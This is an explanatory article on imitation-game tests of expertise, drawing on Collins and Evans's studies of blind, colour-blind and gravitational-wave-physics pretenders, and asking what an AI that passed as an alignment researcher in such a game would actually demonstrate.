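# Imitation-game tests of expertise, and what an AI that passed as an alignment researcher would show

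## What is an imitation-game test of expertise?

An imitation game is a test in which a judge questions hidden respondents and tries to tell a real member of some group from someone pretending to be one. Alan Turing adapted it from a parlour game in 1950 as a test of machine intelligence. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans later used it to study expertise, by asking how far an outsider can pass as, say, a physicist without being able to do any physics. The same test could be tried with an AI. Suppose some alignment researchers questioned a hidden colleague and a hidden AI about their field for as long as they liked, and could not say which was which. This might show that the AI can do alignment research, or only that it can talk about alignment research extremely well, or something in between.

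Alignment research aims to make AI systems reliably pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment researchers design training methods, build tests for deceptive or reckless behaviour, and try to work out from a model's internal activity why it does what it does. Many of them want to hand some of this work to AI systems, because AI is improving much faster than anyone can train new researchers, and a system that could do the research could run in thousands of copies at once. Some of the work would be easy to check, such as an experiment with a clear score. But it takes judgement to tell whether a safety argument is flawed, or whether a method that works on today's models will still work on stronger ones, and a bad answer can look just like a good one until it's too late. Nobody can be sure of the aims of the system that gave the answer, either. People may therefore want to judge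 the system as they judge human colleagues whose work they cannot redo, by talking to it and seeing whether it seems to understand the subject.

*Large language models eroding science understanding* (Collins, Grote and colleagues, 2026) points out that the public often takes fluency as a sign of technical expertise because it has few other reliable signs to go on, and that most people had never before met a machine that could pass as an expert through language. That worry is about laypeople, but the judges in an imitation game are practitioners, who ought to be a good deal harder to fool.

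### One round of the game

The basic game has three players: a judge and two respondents, one of whom is a pretender. *The Modified Imitation Game* (Arsal, Suss and colleagues, 2021) describes an early study that used blind and sighted people. The players sat apart and did not know one another's identity or role. The judge sent a question by text message, both respondents typed a reply, and the judge compared the replies side by side before asking another question. Judges can ask as many questions as they like, but typically ask six to eight. At the end, the judge guesses which respondent is the pretender, says how confident they are, and gives their reasons.

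The judge and the non-pretender both belong to the group under study, and the pretender does not. Evans, Collins and colleagues (2019), in *Groups and Individuals*, tell the non-pretender to answer naturally, from their own experience, and not to guess what a typical member would say, while the pretender must answer as if they belonged. Judges write their own questions. The organisers advise them only on form, telling them to ask for reasons or explanations, because one-word answers reveal little, and not to ask about people in the room. The practitioners therefore decide what a real member ought to know, so a sociologist can run a game about physics without knowing what a good physics question looks like.

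With two respondents, a judge who guesses at random will be right half the time. The pretenders pass if judges do no better than some stated margin above that. A pass is hard to interpret on its own, since the judges may have been lazy or asked dull questions, so a comparison game helps. In the study of the blind, the identify condition had a blind judge, a blind non-pretender and a sighted pretender. The experimenters expected the judge to catch the pretender, because most sighted people spend little time talking with blind people. In the chance condition, the judge and the non-pretender were sighted and the pretender was blind. The experimenters expected the judge to do no better than guess, because blind people have heard sighted people talk all their lives. If judges catch the pretenders in one condition and miss them in the other, the game can detect at least some pretenders.

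The difficulty of passing depends partly on the group being imitated. Evans and colleagues note that when members of a group have much the same experiences, the pretender must find the one right answer, whereas in a varied group many different answers will sound plausible.

The same team also plays the game on a larger scale by putting questions from live games in an online survey, so that many new pretenders can answer them. They then pair each new set of answers with the original non-pretender's and send the transcripts to new judges, who may never have asked a question themselves.

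Arsal and colleagues went further and took the questioning away from judges altogether. They asked blind and sighted people to report their thoughts about crossing a street, once genuinely and once in imitation of the other group, and then gave judges the transcripts one at a time to mark as genuine or imitated. This let them measure sensitivity, written d′, which is how well a judge separates the real answers from the imitations. In its textbook form,

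d′ = z(H) − z(F)

where H is the share of genuine answers that the judge accepts as genuine, F is the share of imitations that the judge accepts, and z converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve. To take made-up figures, a judge who accepts 84% of the genuine answers and 50% of the imitations has a d′ of about 1. A judge who accepts 84% of both has a d′ of 0, which is no better than guessing, however trusting the judge may be. So the measure keeps skill at telling answers apart separate from a general readiness to believe people. What it cost them was the judge's own questions, which they themselves describe as central to the original game.

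### Turing's version

*Imitation of life* (Reisz, 2011) describes a parlour game in which a man and a woman leave the room and answer questions in writing, and everyone else guesses which is the real woman. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) refines this game. The interrogator sits in a separate room and knows the man and the woman only as X and Y. They type their answers so that the interrogator can't identify them by voice. The man tries to cause a wrong guess, while the woman tries to help the interrogator, probably best by telling the truth.

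Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often as before. He proposed this question as a replacement for "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. He predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of guessing correctly after five minutes of questions.

Anybody can be the interrogator in Turing's test, and the machine has to seem human. Collins and Evans need a judge who belongs to the specialist group, and their pretender has to seem like another member of it. Being human doesn't help the pretender, because everybody in the usual version of their game is human. A chatbot could pass Turing's test with small talk about the weather and still fail to convince a plumber that it was one too.

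Collins and Evans (2015) recall in *Expertise Revisited I* that Collins was already running imitation games in the late 1980s, when he tried and failed to show that women were better than men at catching men who pretended to be women. He and Evans began running games designed around expertise only in 2004.

Imitation-game tests of expertise inherit an important limit from Turing's 1950 game. Witnesses may brag as much as they please, but the interrogator "cannot demand practical demonstrations". Turing didn't want to penalise the machine for doing badly in a beauty contest, or the man for losing a race against an aeroplane. A judge can still set small pieces of real work in a typed game, and Turing's own sample questions include an addition sum and a chess problem. But the judge cannot ask a witness to do six months of laboratory work and then examine the results.

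Turing thought that questioning could expose a fake. He compared the game to an oral examination, in which an examiner finds out whether a student understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Collins and Evans also treat conversation as a test of understanding, but they don't think that understanding a job is the same as being able to do it.

### Doing the work and talking about it

Contributory expertise is the ability to do a field's work and add to it. People normally mean this when they call somebody an expert. A plumber who can find and fix a leak has it, and so does a physicist who can build part of a detector.

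Interactional expertise is fluency in a field's language and judgements, gained by talking with its practitioners, without the ability to do its work. In *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge*, Collins (2004) placed it between formal knowledge, the kind found in textbooks, and physical skill. A sports coach who never played the sport may have it, as may a journalist who has covered one science for twenty years.

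The meaning of "interactional expert" varies slightly. Collins and Evans now say that practitioners also have interactional expertise, since they had to learn the language to learn the job, and they call an outsider who has only the language a "special interactional expert". Arsal and colleagues keep "interactional expert" for the outsider, which is simpler and reflects that the idea is interesting because of such outsiders.

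Collins (2016), in *Studies of Expertise and Experience*, argues that a person with interactional expertise can make sound technical judgements, and so is not just bluffing. He calls this "walking the talk". The manager of a large scientific project, for example, has to choose between technologies well enough to keep the scientists' respect, usually without making any day-to-day technical contribution. Peer reviewers rarely have hands-on experience of the exact work they are reviewing, and committees decide technical matters by discussing experimental results.

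He also distinguishes it from what a determined reader can learn from professional journals. Specialists ignore some published papers, and a reader can't tell which ones from the papers themselves.

That last point involves tacit knowledge, which is what practitioners know but have not put, or cannot put, into words. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides it into three kinds. Relational tacit knowledge could be stated, but people keep it secret or don't realize that others need to be told. For example, nobody may think to tell a new colleague that the office printer works only if the tray is closed a certain way. Somatic tacit knowledge covers what people can do with their bodies but cannot describe, such as balancing on a bike (an example from Chicago Reference's summary of his book on the subject). Collective tacit knowledge, such as the rules of a language, belongs to a society,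 and individuals draw on it by living there.

Collins thinks people could in principle spell out relational and somatic tacit knowledge. He sees no way at present to do the same for collective tacit knowledge, though he leaves open that some genius might find one. All three kinds feel alike to the learner, who acquires them by spending time with people who already have them. Collins first encountered this when he studied scientists who were learning to build a new type of laser, which he compared to learning a language. He later decided that much of what they passed to one another was relational, meaning that they could have put it into words but hadn't.

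### Language without practice

Collins and Evans use what they call the separation principle to explain how somebody could understand a job from talk alone. They start from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's notion of a form of life, roughly a group's shared way of acting and making sense of the world. For the group as a whole, language and practice are inseparable, because if nobody played tennis there would be no tennis talk to learn. But one person can learn to understand tennis through immersion in the talk of people who play. "Understand" here refers only to what a person can show in conversation or in answers to questions, and doesn't include physical skills such as serving.

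Collins used talking lions as an early illustration. Lions have no use for chairs, so a society of talking lions would have no word that matched our "chair". But a single talking lion cub raised among people could learn to talk about chairs perfectly well, even though its body isn't suited to sitting in one. A language's concepts depend on the bodies and lives of most of its speakers.

Collins, who has spent decades among gravitational-wave physicists, also argues from the division of labour in their field. Each physicist learns only one or two of the field's jobs and follows everyone else's work through the language they all share. A newcomer learns that language and is given one job, whereas an outsider like Collins learns only the language. By this count, the outsider lacks a single speciality out of a great many and is in the same position as the physicists with regard to the rest. This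 makes it seem much less strange that someone could understand a field without working in it, although critics doubt that practice matters so little to understanding.

An outsider who has learned a field's language still depends on the insiders. Collins and Evans suggest that without continued contact with people who do the work, the outsider's command of the language would fade or develop errors.

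They then make a much bolder claim, the strong interactional hypothesis. They conjecture that someone with only interactional expertise can, in principle, become so fluent in a field's language that no test "involving language alone" could distinguish them from a full contributory expert. In a later wording Collins specifies a person with "maximal" interactional expertise, so the claim covers only the best that anyone could achieve through talk. In his deliberately extreme example, someone who has been blind and in a wheelchair from birth, but has talked about tennis at great length with people who play, could in principle understand the game as well as a lifelong player.

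Collins and Evans call this a bold conjecture, in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense of a claim that risks being proved wrong and so invites others to try to refute it. They admit that they did not really believe it when they set out to test it on blind people in 2007, and they were looking for the point where it would fail.

They also deny that a person must pass an imitation game to count as having interactional expertise. Real games are messy, and most people never get nearly enough time with a field. Instead, they ask anyone who claims the expertise to think through an ideal game, with questions confined to the technical substance, and consider where they would fail.

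Evans and colleagues built the game to detect fluency, and they say that a pretender who wants to succeed needs to display interactional expertise, not contributory expertise. If the strong interactional hypothesis is true, typed questions cannot distinguish a highly fluent outsider from a practitioner, and alignment researchers who failed to spot the AI could not tell from the conversation alone whether it can do their job. If the hypothesis is false, there are questions that only someone who has done the work can answer, and what the researchers learned would depend on whether they had thought to ask them.

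## What happened when people played the game?

In 2004 Collins, Evans and their colleagues in Cardiff tried the game on colour-blindness and on perfect pitch, the rare ability to name a musical note without a reference note. The judges couldn't pick out colour-blind players who pretended to have normal colour vision, but they could pick out players who only pretended to have perfect pitch.

Both sets of pretenders lacked a kind of perception that the people they were imitating had. The researchers explain on Cardiff University's *Publications* page that the pretenders' success depended on the talk they had heard. A colour-blind boy spends his childhood listening to people call grass green and argue about whether a jumper is blue or purple, so he knows what people say about colours even where he can't see the difference. Most people without perfect pitch have had little contact with the few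 who have it. They know roughly what it is but would struggle if a judge asked, say, what it's like to hear a familiar song in the wrong key.

The blind players of 2007, who had been blind from a very early age, did better at passing as sighted than the sighted players did at passing as blind. The sighted players even had an advantage, since anyone can walk around with their eyes shut for a while, but someone blind from birth can't try out seeing. Collins and Evans were surprised that even this hard case didn't show them where the strong interactional hypothesis fails.

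Members of a minority can usually pass as members of the majority, but not the reverse, because they can hardly avoid hearing the majority talk. The blind pretenders may also have had an advantage because varied groups are easier to imitate, as Evans and colleagues noted. If sighted people are a more varied group than blind people, the pretenders had more acceptable answers to choose from. Arsal and colleagues point out that some people played more than one role, so a player could learn something as a non-pretender and use it later as a judge. The original analysis nevertheless treated their results as independent.

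### Counting the guesses

To compare one set of games with another, the Cardiff researchers use an identification ratio:

identification ratio = (right guesses − wrong guesses) ÷ all guesses, including "don't know"

Suppose judges play 20 games, catch the pretender in 14, pick the wrong person in 4 and can't decide in 2. The identification ratio is (14 − 4) ÷ 20, or 0.5. A ratio of 1 means the judges caught every pretender, and 0 means they did no better than guessing. The researchers also refer to a group's pass rate, which rises as the identification ratio falls.

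These figures are for groups, and Collins and Evans warn against applying them to individuals. If blind people pass well as a group, it doesn't follow that any particular blind player could pass.

It also takes many games to get a stable ratio. According to Cardiff University's *The Imitation Game* (2016), a European grant of about €2.26 million paid for games from 2011 to 2016, and universities from Palermo to Uppsala took part. One early aim was to find out how many players it takes to get a ratio that hardly changes when researchers repeat the games in the same place. Collins's games about men and women in the 1980s had been unsuccessful, but with bigger and better-designed games, Collins and Evans later found that male and female judges could both identify pretenders more often than they would by chance.

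People in a majority can sometimes pass as members of a minority. Reisz reports that in early trials with students in Cardiff, straight students were much better at passing as gay than non-churchgoers were at passing as Christians. He takes this as a sign of how far attitudes have changed since Turing's day. The result also fits the idea that contact with a group matters more than its size, if straight students had heard more from gay friends than secular students had from religious ones, which seems likely enough.

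### A sociologist among physicists

The game closest to the one with the AI is Collins's own attempt to pass as a gravitational-wave physicist, because it was about a profession, unlike the games about colour vision and sexuality. Gravitational waves are tiny ripples in space given off by violent events such as the collision of two neutron stars, and physicists spent decades building instruments sensitive enough to detect them.

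Collins first interviewed these physicists in 1972. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s, he went to nearly all their conferences and spent more time with them than with his fellow sociologists, as he recalls in *An 'Imitation Game' concerning gravitational wave physics* (Collins, 2017). He talked physics with them over lunch and dinner, but he couldn't do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help to build the apparatus.

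An argument from 2000 gives some idea of how good the talk was. Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, was planning detectors with arms four kilometres long, and Collins told him that his team hadn't yet learned enough about noise from its 40-metre prototype. Barish gave a seemingly decisive reply, that the prototype was already about as quiet as it needed to be and the longer arms would provide the rest of the sensitivity. Collins asked whether the prototype had been running with power recycling, a set-up that puts more light into the instrument. It hadn't, and the big detectors would need it. Barish readily agreed that the new set-up could bring new noise, but said it would only be "technical noise", which was boring and hard work but no threat to the project.

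Collins had taken his general case from a disaffected LIGO scientist, but he still had a sensible next question at a point where most readers of popular physics would have been stuck. Collins and Evans print the exchange partly to show this, and they invite readers to work out what they would have said to Barish.

In the imitation game, a gravitational-wave physicist wrote seven technical questions, and a second physicist from the field and Collins each answered them by email. Nine more physicists from the field then read both sets of answers, knowing that one set came from Collins. Seven couldn't tell which was which, and the other two picked Collins as the real physicist.

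Victor Rivelles, a physicist who blogged about the game, quotes several of the questions in *Another hoax in physics?* (Rivelles, 2006). Some involved the two main types of gravitational-wave detector, a metal bar that vibrates when a wave passes and an interferometer, which uses lasers to track the movement of mirrors. One question was whether the bar keeps vibrating and the mirrors keep oscillating after a burst of waves has passed. Another was whether a radio wave could have the same effect as a gravitational wave on an interferometer whose end mirrors carried opposite electric charges. A textbook might help with either question, but the respondent would have to picture how the instrument behaves.

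Most of the judges said they didn't know which player was the physicist, but people often get this result wrong. *Nature* ran the story under the headline "Sociologist fools physics judges". UPI's *Faking it for physicists* (2006) opens with the claim that Collins fooled the panel into believing he was a physicist, but then gives the correct figures. Rivelles wrote that seven of the nine judges chose Collins, one chose the real physicist and one was undecided.

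Rivelles also reports that eight more judges, mostly from the humanities, read the answers and five of them identified the real physicist. Five out of eight could easily be luck, and it would be odd if these judges had done better than the physicists. He also got the physicists' votes wrong, so this count may not be reliable either.

With no right guesses and two wrong ones, the identification ratio is −2 ÷ 9, or about −0.2. That is a pass, but a weak one, because only two of the nine judges made a choice. The other seven might have guessed better than chance if the organisers had forced them to choose, or they might have split evenly.

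The organisers had also removed several clues. They edited the answers to hide differences in style, told the judges to concentrate on the substance, and kept out personal questions, such as who had supervised the respondent's PhD. These restrictions seem fair, since writing style has little to do with understanding physics. They also banned mathematical questions, which the reviewer in Physics World's *Spot the physicist* thought would have given Collins away at once. The judges could only read answers to somebody else's questions, so a judge who found one of Collins's answers slightly off could not press him on it the way Collins had pressed Barish.

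### The 2015 game

After the mid-2000s Collins saw much less of the physicists, and by 2015 he was going to about one meeting a year. He suspected that his expertise had faded and decided to check. Sathyaprakash, a professor of physics at Cardiff, wrote eight new questions. One was whether an analyst could separate two identical signals that arrived a second apart. Another was how ten times more laser power would affect a detector's sensitivity at different frequencies.

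This time Collins added more people for comparison. The nine who answered were three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, two social scientists who knew his work on the field, and Collins himself. The markers read the 72 answers in random order. They gave an answer 4 points if its author seemed to know gravitational-wave physics, 3 if the author seemed to understand it, 2 if the author was unconvincing and 1 if the author seemed not to know the subject. Each person's total could therefore range from 8 to 32. This was more of a marking exercise than an imitation game, since no judge questioned anyone or had to choose between two people.

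The average totals were as follows, with a row for each group that answered and a column for each group that marked.

| Who answered | Marked by 4 other gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| 3 astronomers or astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
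| 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

The specialists scored Collins only two points below their own colleagues and six points above the astronomers, who had spent their careers in a neighbouring science. The astronomers averaged about 2.4 points per answer and the social scientists about 2.1, so the specialists found both groups' answers close to unconvincing. Collins concludes that there are no general "science experts in white coats", only people who know one speciality or another.

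The astronomers were not complete outsiders, either. The one who did best told Collins he had drawn on seminars by gravitational-wave researchers, popular articles, and papers he had read for peer-review and policy committees. Peer review is one of Collins's standard examples of interactional expertise, but judging by these marks, either some reviewers have rather little of it or they rely on something else, such as a general sense of how physics experiments go wrong.

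The markers differed as much as the people who answered. The specialists marked their colleagues and the social scientists ten points apart. The two social scientists who knew Collins's work marked the same groups seven points apart. The two who didn't know it gave both groups 19 and Collins 20, their highest mark, because everyone who wrote confidently about noise and mirrors sounded about equally expert to them.

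Collins later gave the answers to two more physicists, one in theoretical optics and one in particle physics, at a university that did little gravitational-wave research. Together they gave the specialists an average of 22 and everyone else 18. But one had marked nearly at random, with averages of 19, 18, 19 and 17 for the four groups in the table's order. The other's averages were 25, 18, 18 and 19, making him or her the only marker to put Collins far below the specialists. Collins finds this puzzling and wonders whether something in his style gave him away. If so, the specialists either missed it or didn't care about it.

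Social scientists with some exposure to the field therefore told the groups apart better than two professional physicists without it. The sample was very small. The social scientists may also have recognised Collins's way of arguing from his books, although that wouldn't explain why they also rated the specialists above the astronomers.

### How fluency fades

The specialists gave Collins a mark of 25, which was better than he had expected, but he thinks it understates how much he had lost. He found more evidence in the marks he gave, which were 28 for himself and only 23 for the gravitational-wave physicists. Some of this gap was natural, because people don't write down answers they think are wrong. He marked the answers four months after writing his own, though, and recognised only two of them as his. When he went back over his low marks for the physicists, he found one case of carelessness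 and two where he had not understood their answers.

Collins's clearest mistake was about gravity gradients. The gravitational pull on a detector's mirrors changes slightly whenever a mass moves nearby, and this can look like a signal or hide one. One question was what noise would be reduced by operating the Einstein Telescope, a proposed detector, underground at very low temperatures. Collins thought gravity gradients were the most important reason to build underground. He believed they came mostly from wind, which changes the density of the air above the detector, and that going a short way down would deal with them. The physicists gave different answers, and he marked them as wrong.

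Collins had to make many inquiries before he found out that they were right. His account had been correct ten years earlier, but physicists had since worked out that the effect of the air was small and that the serious problem was tiny ripples in the ground. Avoiding those would mean going much deeper, which few people were planning to do because there were other ways to compensate. Collins had been away from the field and had no sign that his knowledge was out of date, so he felt sure enough of it to mark down the people who knew better.

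He reckons that if he had still been spending his time with the physicists, he would have given them about 25, plus another point for the answer he had marked carelessly. He was also shaky on how a detector's performance at low frequencies affects what it can measure about a pair of colliding stars. He thinks a short conversation could have filled any of these technical gaps.

Collins was more worried about losing what he calls domain-specific discrimination, practitioners' knowledge of which colleagues, papers and claims in their field deserve to be taken seriously. In September 2015 the detectors picked up the first gravitational wave to be confirmed, and Collins kept 104 of the physicists' emails from the first two days. They came from 45 people, of whom he knew roughly 20. He guesses he would have known about 40 a few years earlier. When he told one scientist that a certain argument struck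 him as very weird, the scientist agreed, but added that it was less weird considering who had made it. Collins couldn't have worked that out himself because he didn't know the person.

None of the eight questions tested this kind of knowledge, so a respondent could do very well without knowing whose objections to worry about, and the markers would have had no reason to notice.

The evidence that fluency fades comes from one man testing himself. The questions and scoring method were different the second time, so the difference between his two results doesn't measure how much fluency he lost. His gravity-gradient mistake is still convincing evidence, because he can say what he believed, when it was right and when it stopped being right.

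### Crossing a street

The street-crossing test by Arsal and colleagues was much larger. Eight blind and eight sighted people each gave one genuine and one imitated account, and 221 judges read or listened to all 32.

The judges included 46 blind people and 136 mostly young sighted people who said they did not often socialise with blind people. The other 39 were sighted orientation-and-mobility specialists, who teach blind people to get around. They had master's degrees in the subject and averaged 13 years' experience.

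The sensitivity scores (d′) were:

| Judges | Real blind people against sighted pretenders | Real sighted people against blind pretenders |
|---|---|---|
| Blind people | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Sighted mobility specialists | 0.68 | 0.40 |
| Other sighted people | 0.44 | 0.67 |

None of these is very high. A judge with no lean towards belief or doubt would be right about 68% of the time with a d′ of 0.94 and about 59% with a d′ of 0.44. But all three groups leaned towards believing people.

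The blind judges were clearly better than the ordinary sighted judges at catching sighted people who pretended to be blind. The players' descriptions of crossing a road suggest why. One blind man said he waves a hand forward before stepping out with his guide dog, so that drivers turning right see he is going. He also worried about whether the kerb was rounded or straight, because he uses it to line himself up. A sighted pretender talked sensibly about listening to the traffic and feeling for markings with a cane, but much of his account was about the beeps and spoken countdowns at crossings, which any sighted pedestrian has heard. When blind judges correctly accepted a blind person's account, they tended to use more comparisons and more certain language in their explanations than the sighted judges did. Arsal and colleagues take this to mean that the blind judges were checking the account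 against their own lives.

The mobility specialists scored between the blind judges and the other sighted judges, as the theory of interactional expertise would predict. But the gap between them and the other sighted judges could be chance (p = 0.076), so the experiment doesn't show that years of working with blind people made them better judges. Perhaps teaching blind people to cross roads is a different kind of contact from living among them. The specialists also never had to pretend to be blind, so they may have been fluent without being good at spotting other people's mistakes.

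The judges may also have had an easy clue in the length of the descriptions. Genuine blind descriptions averaged 338 words and sighted imitations only 184, so anyone who trusted the longer accounts would have done better than chance. This could explain why even the sighted students scored a d′ of 0.44, but it doesn't easily explain why blind judges did twice as well, since everybody read the same texts. Length is also partly a result of expertise, because people who cross streets blind every day have more to say about it.

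The figures for blind pretenders conflict with Collins and Evans's earlier finding that blind people could pass as sighted, which Arsal and colleagues had expected to see again. Sighted judges detected the blind pretenders with a d′ of 0.67, and length gave them almost no help, because the genuine and imitated accounts were both around 80 words long. A lifetime of listening to sighted people had not taught the blind players to describe a street crossing well enough to satisfy these judges. Only the blind judges failed to do clearly better than chance.

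Differences between the two experiments could explain some of this. Arsal and colleagues allowed no questions, so pretenders had to decide for themselves what a sighted person would mention. They might have done better if a judge had asked, though a judge who can ask questions can also look for weak spots, which should make passing harder. The blind players always gave their genuine account before their imitation, and the sighted players did the opposite, so practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison.

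In all these games, people who had spent a long time in a group's conversation usually imitated it better than people who hadn't, though the blind players who pretended to be sighted show that even a lifetime of it is not always enough. Whether anyone noticed the difference depended heavily on who was judging. Blind judges noticed things in a sighted person's account that sighted judges missed, and gravitational-wave physicists saw a ten-point gap where two social scientists saw none. Even a professional physicist who marked answers for Collins could hardly tell the specialists' from a sociologist's. An AI that convinced clever people from outside alignment research would therefore have shown very little about its grasp of the field, even if some of them were computer scientists.

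## Can a person understand a field without practising it?

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought that if Collins could pass as a gravitational-wave physicist without doing any physics, there must be something strange about the field. From the early 1990s until Dreyfus died in 2017, the two had a friendly argument about whether anyone can understand a practice without taking part in it.

The argument began with computers. In 1967 Dreyfus published a paper called "Why Computers Must Have Bodies in Order to Be Intelligent". He believed that people become experts by doing things with their bodies, and that we understand chairs because we can sit on them. Doug Lenat, an AI pioneer, replied with the case of Madeleine, whom Oliver Sacks had written about in 1985. She had been blind and severely disabled from birth but had become completely fluent by talking at length with her carers. Lenat concluded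 that a computer could also become fluent without a human-like body.

Collins agreed with Lenat about Madeleine but still thought computers couldn't be intelligent, because nobody could bring one up as a member of a society. Collins and Evans trace the separation principle to this argument, because Madeleine seemed to have learned from other people's talk about things she could never do herself. The theory of interactional expertise therefore began in a dispute about AI, before Collins had named it.

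Dreyfus never accepted the idea. According to Collins's *Interactional Imogen* (2020), Dreyfus ended up having to claim that no sports coach could be any good without having played the sport at the highest level. Collins is not neutral, though. Evan Selinger, a philosopher who took Dreyfus's side, published an article in 2008 titled "Collins's incorrect depiction of Dreyfus's critique of artificial intelligence".

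### How much of a body?

Selinger and Mix (2004), in *On interactional expertise*, argued that Collins had misunderstood embodiment, the way having a body shapes what a person can understand. Selinger pressed the point in later exchanges. Madeleine could do very little with her body, but it still had a front and a back and gave her a sense of up and down. Perhaps she extrapolated from what she had felt to things she had never done, in which case talk wasn't her only source of understanding.

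Collins answers that this would explain too much. If any bodily experience let people work out what other activities involve, anyone who could do anything would understand every speciality. The argument also wouldn't help Dreyfus with the coaches, because a coach who has never played has a front and a back just as the players do. Selinger would need to say how much people can extrapolate from bodily experience. But Collins's position has a similar gap, since he allows that people may need some minimal body to learn a language at all and can't say how minimal.

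Collins has changed his mind about what Madeleine's case shows, and now calls his support for Lenat "over-hasty". Cats and dogs grow up surrounded by human talk and never learn to join in. Madeleine could learn because she had a human brain, which had evolved in a species that walks upright, uses its hands and speaks. A computer doesn't inherit such a brain, so her fluency is much weaker evidence about computers than Lenat thought. This doesn't affect Collins's claim that a capable person from any group could in principle come to understand any other group's practices through talk, because he sees no reason to think that human groups differ biologically in their capacity for language.

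The Imogen of Collins's title is an imaginary white woman who mixes with a black community and becomes its political representative. A reader of his draft objected that she would surely have to suffer racism herself to understand it. Collins concedes that talk probably can't give anyone the experience of childbirth or torture. But he counts only what a person can show in conversation as understanding, so lacking an experience counts against Imogen only if it changes her answers.

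Collins's use of the imitation game as the test of understanding comes close to settling the question by definition. If practitioners know something that never affects what they say, the game can't detect it, and Collins doesn't count it as understanding, even though it could affect what they do in their work.

Selinger and Mix also complained that Collins had put activists, sociologists, critics, journalists and some science administrators into one category, as if they all knew the same sort of thing. Other critics wanted to loosen the category further so that more members of the public could take part in technical decisions. Collins and Evans responded by setting a minimum standard, based on how long someone has spent in conversation with the specialists and whether they know which publications the specialists take seriously.

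Their example is a 1996 paper by the physicist Joseph Weber, which linked his early claims to have detected gravitational waves with bursts of gamma rays. Gravitational-wave physicists ignored it. An outsider who cited it as serious evidence would show that they had read about the field without spending much time in it. By the same test, parents who believed that the MMR vaccine had caused their children's autism were not interactional experts, however much they had read, because they couldn't tell which papers the specialists had dismissed.

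### Does it help to see the work?

Collins and Evans supervised Rodrigo Ribeiro's PhD, and he later spent a year in Berkeley working with Dreyfus. In 2016 he and a colleague, Lima, argued that the kind of contact people have with a practice determines how well they understand it. Some people only hear practitioners talk, others also see the work being done, which Ribeiro calls physical contiguity, and others do it themselves. Ribeiro had studied the training of novice mine workers, and he and Lima reported that trainees found it helpful to visit their future workplace. They also said that nobody had produced an example of a person who had learned from talk alone; even Collins had toured the gravitational-wave detectors.

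Collins and Evans (2016), in *A thousand words is worth a picture*, reply that Ribeiro and Lima have confused what is helpful with what is necessary. Seeing the work helps, and any sensible fieldworker would take the chance to do so. But the training courses weren't designed to test how much someone can learn from talk alone, so they can't show the limit of that learning.

Collins also doubts that he learned much physics from looking at detectors. A visitor to one sees miles of concrete covers, some large steel tubes and a control room full of screens, most of which Collins still can't read. His visits gave him small talk, such as the sunset over Rattlesnake Mountain or the conference-room chairs with stickers from the Super-Conducting Super-Collider. More importantly, the visits let him meet the people he needed to talk to.

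Collins and Evans also mention Francis Halzen, the director of IceCube, a $270 million neutrino detector buried in the ice at the South Pole. Halzen had never been there, but he told Collins by telephone that he had often visited the laboratory near his university where engineers built the components. Collins and Evans admit that these visits make the anecdote inconclusive.

A story from Japan is better evidence that a person can understand a field without practising it. The TAMA detector in Tokyo suffered from unexplained noise, and many physicists blamed stray light bouncing off the inside of the beam tube. The sociologist Collins was told by his host that this couldn't be right, because knocking or shaking the tube had no effect on the output. Collins no longer remembers whether he tried it. Later, at a conference in Kyoto, the physicist Gary Sanders, LIGO's project manager, repeated the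 stray-light explanation, and Collins talked him out of it by describing the test, which Collins may only have heard about. Sanders already knew a great deal about such machines, so the story shows less about what a complete newcomer could learn from words.

The games with blind players are better evidence, because a blind person cannot watch anything. One sighted judge asked how accurately people can tell whether a tennis ball touched the line or landed a millimetre or two out. A blind player pretending to be sighted answered that a tennis player often can't judge, because the player isn't usually parallel with the line, and that even a line judge couldn't see a gap of one millimetre. These players had lost their sight in early childhood, so the organisers told judges to ask only about adult life. Collins and Evans add that the players, given their age and nationality, wouldn't have come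 across millimetres while they could still see.

Selinger might call this extrapolation, since anyone can feel how small a millimetre is. But the blind player couldn't have learned by touch where players stand in relation to the line, or that tennis has line judges, and must have learned these things from other people.

Ribeiro and Lima also object that the game measures the judge as much as the pretender. For example, colour-blind people know that others wrongly believe the colour-blind read traffic lights by the position of the lamps. A colour-blind judge can ask about traffic lights and wait for the pretender to make that mistake. Collins and Evans agree that all three players affect the result. They add that the judge learned what other people believe by talking to them, which is also interactional expertise.

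### Colour without sight

Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and other neuroscientists at Johns Hopkins University studied this question without an imitation game, by comparing how 20 people blind from birth and 19 sighted people understand colour (Barratt, 2021, *Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly*).

The researchers first asked blind and sighted participants for the usual colours of 54 objects, and whether two objects of the same kind would probably be the same colour. Only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, whereas nearly all the sighted ones did. But both groups expected two strawberries or two stop signs to be the same colour, and thought this less likely for two books.

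Next, the participants imagined an island with unfamiliar objects, such as a green gem that the islanders used for power. They had to guess whether another object of the same kind would be the same colour. Neither group could have seen these objects or heard anyone talk about them, but both reasoned about them as they had about real ones. Finally, the researchers asked why things have the colours they do. About half of each group attributed the colour of things like stop signs to convention, and about a quarter said the colour made the object easier to see.

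In the National Eye Institute's *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* (2021), Bedny says, "Talking to people conveys in-depth understanding of color better than arbitrary color facts." These results contradict the common assumption that an outsider can pick up facts from talk but will miss the deeper understanding. They make some sense, because people explain puzzling things to one another but rarely mention that bananas are yellow. A judge might therefore catch a fluent outsider more easily by asking about a mundane fact than by asking a clever question.

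People can give similar answers even when their minds work differently. *Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers* (2025) summarises earlier work in which blind and sighted adults gave almost identical judgements of how close words such as "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning. But brain recordings showed that blind people process a word like "rainbow" differently from a word like "rain", which names something they can perceive.

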